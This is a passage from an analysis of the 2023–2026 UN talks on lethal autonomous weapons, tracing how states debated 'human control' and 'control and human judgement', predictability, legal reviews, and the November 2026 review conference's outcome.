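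The United States was the most thorough sceptic. It argued that human control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets is not always necessary, because almost every delegation's country already owns weapons in which machines perform those functions. It added that letting a computer make a decision that saves civilians is more ethical than leaving them to die. Part of this disagreement is about the word "control", since the two sides could approve of the same missile-defence battery and still disagree about whether people control it. On the ICRC's definition they do, because they decide where and when it operates and can limit what it fires at.

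The American objection to the phrase itself is harder to dismiss. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), the United Nations transcript of 4 March, records the United States saying that delegations were explaining the phrase inconsistently. It asked why states would need a label if they could agree on the measures. Britain had also heard little agreement on what the labels meant, and suggested using plainer words. Norway answered that the concept gives the work direction and the measures give the concept its content. Austria proposed an introductory sentence saying that states achieve human control "through the following measures", and the December text has a similar sentence.

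### Predictability and explainability

The July 2024 draft said that a weapon's effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Some delegations thought these properties would help deal with the risks of AI in weapons. Many wanted a shared understanding of the terms first, and a few wanted to delete them because they are not intrinsic to IHL. All four terms were still in the November 2024 draft, but none is in the December 2025 version.

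Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", arguing that human control is not meaningful without them. Several participants in the January 2026 consultation also noticed that they were missing. Under the December text, those responsible must still be able to anticipate the weapon's effects "adequately", and testing should establish what the weapon can and cannot do. This covers much of what "predictable" and "reliable" would have added, but it does not replace "traceable" and "explainable". Tests might show that a weapon picks the right vehicle 98 times in 100, which helps a commander predict its behaviour, but an investigator would still need to trace and explain the other two strikes.

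Australia later said the drafting problem was that the terms had separate technical meanings. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, it said that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, and supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately". An August draft had already restored part of the language by requiring a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", which the ICRC (2026) welcomed.

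### An illustration: a loitering munition

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. It searches an area 15 kilometres square for up to 90 minutes and attacks the first radar whose signal matches a stored profile. Nobody approves the final dive. Under the December definition the munition is an autonomous weapon, even though a person has set the target parameters. Ireland had mentioned loitering munitions in March 2025 as weapons that states might regulate instead of prohibiting.

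The 2023 wording adds little to this commander's duties under the general law. The ban on use does not apply, because a commander could use the munition lawfully in at least some places. Control "is needed", and the boundary and time limit arguably provide it. The state should limit the target type, area and duration where necessary and train the operator. IHL already requires the commander to look for civilians near likely radar sites.

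Under the December 2025 wording, the commander would ask whether the munition's effects are predictable in this area. If a civilian airport inside the boundary has a radar with a similar signal, the effects may not be predictable, and the commander might have to redraw the boundary before using the munition lawfully. A person should also assess the legal consequences of letting the machine choose the radar, and the munition should not be able to extend its own search significantly. The text recommends either a means of timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, so the commander could launch the munition with a self-destruct timer and no communications link.

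The requirements of "meaningful human control" depend on whose version the commander follows. For Horowitz and Scharre, an informed decision at launch could be enough, provided the munition is well tested and the commander has enough information to judge the attack lawful. The organisation Article 36, in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, wanted users to know what would trigger a strike in the actual circumstances of use, so this commander would need to know which other signals in the area might match the profile. Roff and Moyes would also want a capacity for timely intervention, and a new human decision before the munition's operator began another attack.

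Suppose that, an hour after launch, several ambulances stop beside the radar. If the munition has a link, the commander can call it off, provided somebody sees the ambulances in time. If it has only a timer, the commander cannot carry out IHL's duty to suspend the attack, because no order can reach the munition. The state would still have followed the December text's recommendation on deactivation. In Human Rights Watch's view, the commander's control would have been inadequate from the start, because the last human assessment could be up to 90 minutes old when the munition struck.

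## The 2026 consensus text and the change to "control and human judgement"

The GGE had one session left to agree its final report, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch had circulated a draft on 7 July, according to the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. By then the central sentence no longer contained the adjective "context-appropriate". Under the July draft, human judgement and control "are needed" to uphold compliance with international law, but this does not necessarily mean constant, direct control by a person.

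The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027 and urged states not to weaken it. The ICRC also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people, because such a weapon might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Its second proposed addition would restore the limit to objects that are military "by nature". The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, which an autonomous weapon might strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians. This is much less likely to happen with a tank.

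### Reversing the phrase

Some states, including Israel, still objected to "human judgement and control". For the September session, in den Bosch suggested "control and human judgement" instead, and added a sentence saying that human beings would exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. In this order "human" describes only "judgement", so only the new sentence makes clear that people exercise the control.

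Delegations debated the change on 1 September, in a session that the United Nations transcribed automatically. Israel welcomed the change. It argued that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggests that somebody must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, although people can exercise judgement much earlier, when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission or switch it on.

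Britain supported the reversal for a different reason. It argued that armed forces control their weapons in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only one kind. A software boundary that keeps a drone inside its sector would be another. In Britain's view, judgement has to stay human because the law requires people to weigh the expected effects of an attack, and measures of control put that judgement into practice.

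Pakistan replied that people always carry out the control measures, since they draw the boundary, limit the duration, choose the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. A text that attaches "human" only to "judgement" could be read to mean that a machine can control itself. Sri Lanka worried that if control became a purely technical matter, it would be harder to hold a commander criminally responsible for a software failure, because war crimes depend on a person's intent and knowledge.

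Britain and Pakistan were closer than they sounded, since a person also sets Britain's software boundary. Greece, Canada and Bulgaria could accept the new word order as long as the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Norway was more reluctant and called the old phrase "already a major concession". Belgium recalled that it had originally wanted "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to apply "human" to both "control" and "judgement".

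### Is a decision before launch enough?

Norway and Pakistan thought the words "provided they determine" required too little, while Israel thought they required too much. Norway read them as suggesting that a determination made before activation is always enough. It pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan objected to "provided" because it turns the determination into a condition that a state can satisfy once. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack will be lawful, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Israel's concern was that the words might require a human determination for every use.

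Ireland had proposed an alternative that would require people, however they exercised control, to make the necessary legal judgements and remain able to act on them "throughout the operation of the system". This would probably rule out launching the loitering munition for 90 minutes with only a timer, since the commander could do nothing about ambulances that arrived after an hour. Under the chair's sentence, an honest determination at launch might be enough.

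Singapore objected that Ireland's wording implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to think and intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which people cannot abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it.

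Norway answered that Ireland's wording does not require constant control, only that whenever the law requires a judgement, people can apply the result to the weapon at that point. This reading deals with Singapore's example fairly well. The crew of an air-defence battery cannot assess each interception, but they can decide when to arm the battery and which part of the sky it covers, and they can switch it off when an airliner is due. Norway's reading is a weaker answer to Finland's worry about the wording. "Throughout the operation" sounds like a continuous duty, and a government that signed up to it would have to trust others to read it as Norway did.

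The United States had suggested that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but asked what "giving effect" would require. If it meant only acting with care and diligence, a diligent commander would meet the standard whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. This distinction is more useful than the one between direct and indirect control because a commander can take care and still be unable to stop a strike.

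The ICRC took a middle position, repeating its view that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack but not necessarily the weapon itself. It did not regard this as a new rule, because existing rules require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. It also shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should extend beyond the determination to the action that follows.

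### Requirements or a toolbox

The chair's text listed measures for exercising control: a responsible chain of command with a human legal assessment, limits on the weapon's effects, human authorisation for substantial changes to mission parameters, and timely deactivation. The ICRC and Egypt insisted that all of these were required. The ICRC noted that the list set no maximum area or duration, so states would still have wide discretion. Israel, Australia and Canada regarded the measures as options that depend on the circumstances. In den Bosch's wording avoided the question. Norway, which thought the solution clever, said it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" ensure control through such measures.

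The American position was more detailed than either. The United States held that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It found the chair's wording on effects too weak in one respect, because the law requires more than that someone "can" limit them. It thought deactivation and intervention were sometimes impossible, and wanted to qualify them with "to the extent feasible".

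With that qualification, the United States proposed a new measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. It was responding to Ireland's concern about the time that can pass between a human judgement and the strike. The offer is notable because the United States had opposed a duty to interrupt attacks in 2023, but "feasible" would still let a state launch a weapon that it had no practical way of recalling.

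China wanted human control to be the core of the text and would have accepted the old word order. But it also asked the chair to cut the limits on duration, area and scale and keep only those on types of target. A state's preferred phrase therefore did not reliably indicate how much control it would accept.

Two smaller drafting points would make a practical difference. The chair had deleted a limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit back because it requires somebody to authorise further attacks once a weapon has made a set number. Belgium noticed that the "a human" who could approve a change to the mission might work for the manufacturer, and wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system.

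### What the group adopted

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegations on the evening of 1 September that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on the human element. He moved the subject into informal consultations and circulated a revised draft on 3 September. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone". India thought the paragraphs on the human element were in good shape, but Pakistan wanted more work on the sentence about control, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September.

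When in den Bosch presented the report to the review conference's preparatory committee a week later, he still used the reversed order, describing a requirement of control and human judgement, together with a specification of how they are exercised. His presentation is in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

Paragraph numbers changed during the week. The sentence on control was in paragraph 36 during the debate of 1 September and in paragraph 35 of the 3 September draft. The measures moved from paragraph 38 to paragraph 37, and Türkiye cited them as paragraph 36 just before adoption.

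| Subject | 2023 report | 2026 text, in the chair's and delegations' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | None | Capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator |
| Control | "Needed" for compliance with international law | Control and human judgement required for compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, with a specification of how |
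| Limits on targets, time and area | States should impose them where necessary | In essence the 2023 wording, with clarification to make it operational |
| Changes to the mission | Not covered | A measure on material changes to mission parameters |
| Understanding the weapon | Training for operators | People can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Legal reviews | States encouraged to share good practice | States "must" carry them out; Türkiye reads this as binding only states that already have the duty |
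| Accountability | Not covered, apart from training | A set of measures on responsibility and accountability |

The consensus text's largest gain over the 2023 report is that it includes human judgement beside control and describes how both work. It is less clear whether the measures are mandatory. Before adoption, Türkiye listed several paragraphs that use "must", but not the paragraphs on control and its measures. Türkiye did not present the list as complete, but the omission fits the chair's attempt to make the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

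The main deletion was a paragraph in the CCW GGE on LAWS's December 2025 rolling text that would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It made an exception for training and countermeasures. According to the UN transcript, In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Chile and New Zealand regretted the deletion. Like the 2023 report, the elements now prohibit the use of unlawful weapons but do not separately ban building or selling them.

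States also disagreed until late in the week over the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Britain told the group on 2 September that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not to finding the person responsible. It preferred "explainability" alone, according to the United Nations transcript. Chile complained the next day that the revised draft did not give explainability the same status as the other three.

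### Readings of the consensus

In a statement shortly before adoption (UN transcript, 4 September), Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. It read "must" as referring only to obligations each state already has. This reading matters for Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

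The statement does not change the text for anyone else, but Türkiye was not the only state to read it this way. Australia had said on 1 September that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a separate obligation. Denmark agreed that IHL contains no explicit rule requiring human control, but thought that using an autonomous weapon lawfully always requires some form of human involvement.

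Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations. It blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute, and said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia welcomed the report and called human control an important element in complying with IHL. However, it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

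Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report did not fully reflect the progress made over three years but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari was more doubtful about what states had agreed to control. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examined the report's new description of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argued that under the looser wording, a network might use one sensor to find a target and another to confirm it. The combination could change from one attack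 to the next, so it would be hard to say in advance what belongs to the weapon system.

That is a problem for control as well as definition, because a commander who does not know which components are feeding the weapon will struggle to anticipate its effects. Before adoption, In den Bosch settled a related point. If the people planning an attack select a particular enemy formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets". If they give the weapon a class of targets and it chooses among them, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The loitering munition that attacks any radar matching a stored profile is therefore autonomous.

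### The review conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the review conference endorse its elements, without prejudging whether they would become a treaty, and decide by consensus how to continue. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reported that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

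The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. At its mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 18 November the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", returning to the older phrase that the GGE had avoided.

Support from about 100 states was not enough in a body that decides by consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters's *'Killer robots'* (2026). When the conference ended on 21 November, it gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument from the September elements but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Reuters attributed the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition, while Jurist blamed both Russia and the United States in the headline of *UN arms conference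 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Human rights groups were disappointed, and a diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which called for states to revisit a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
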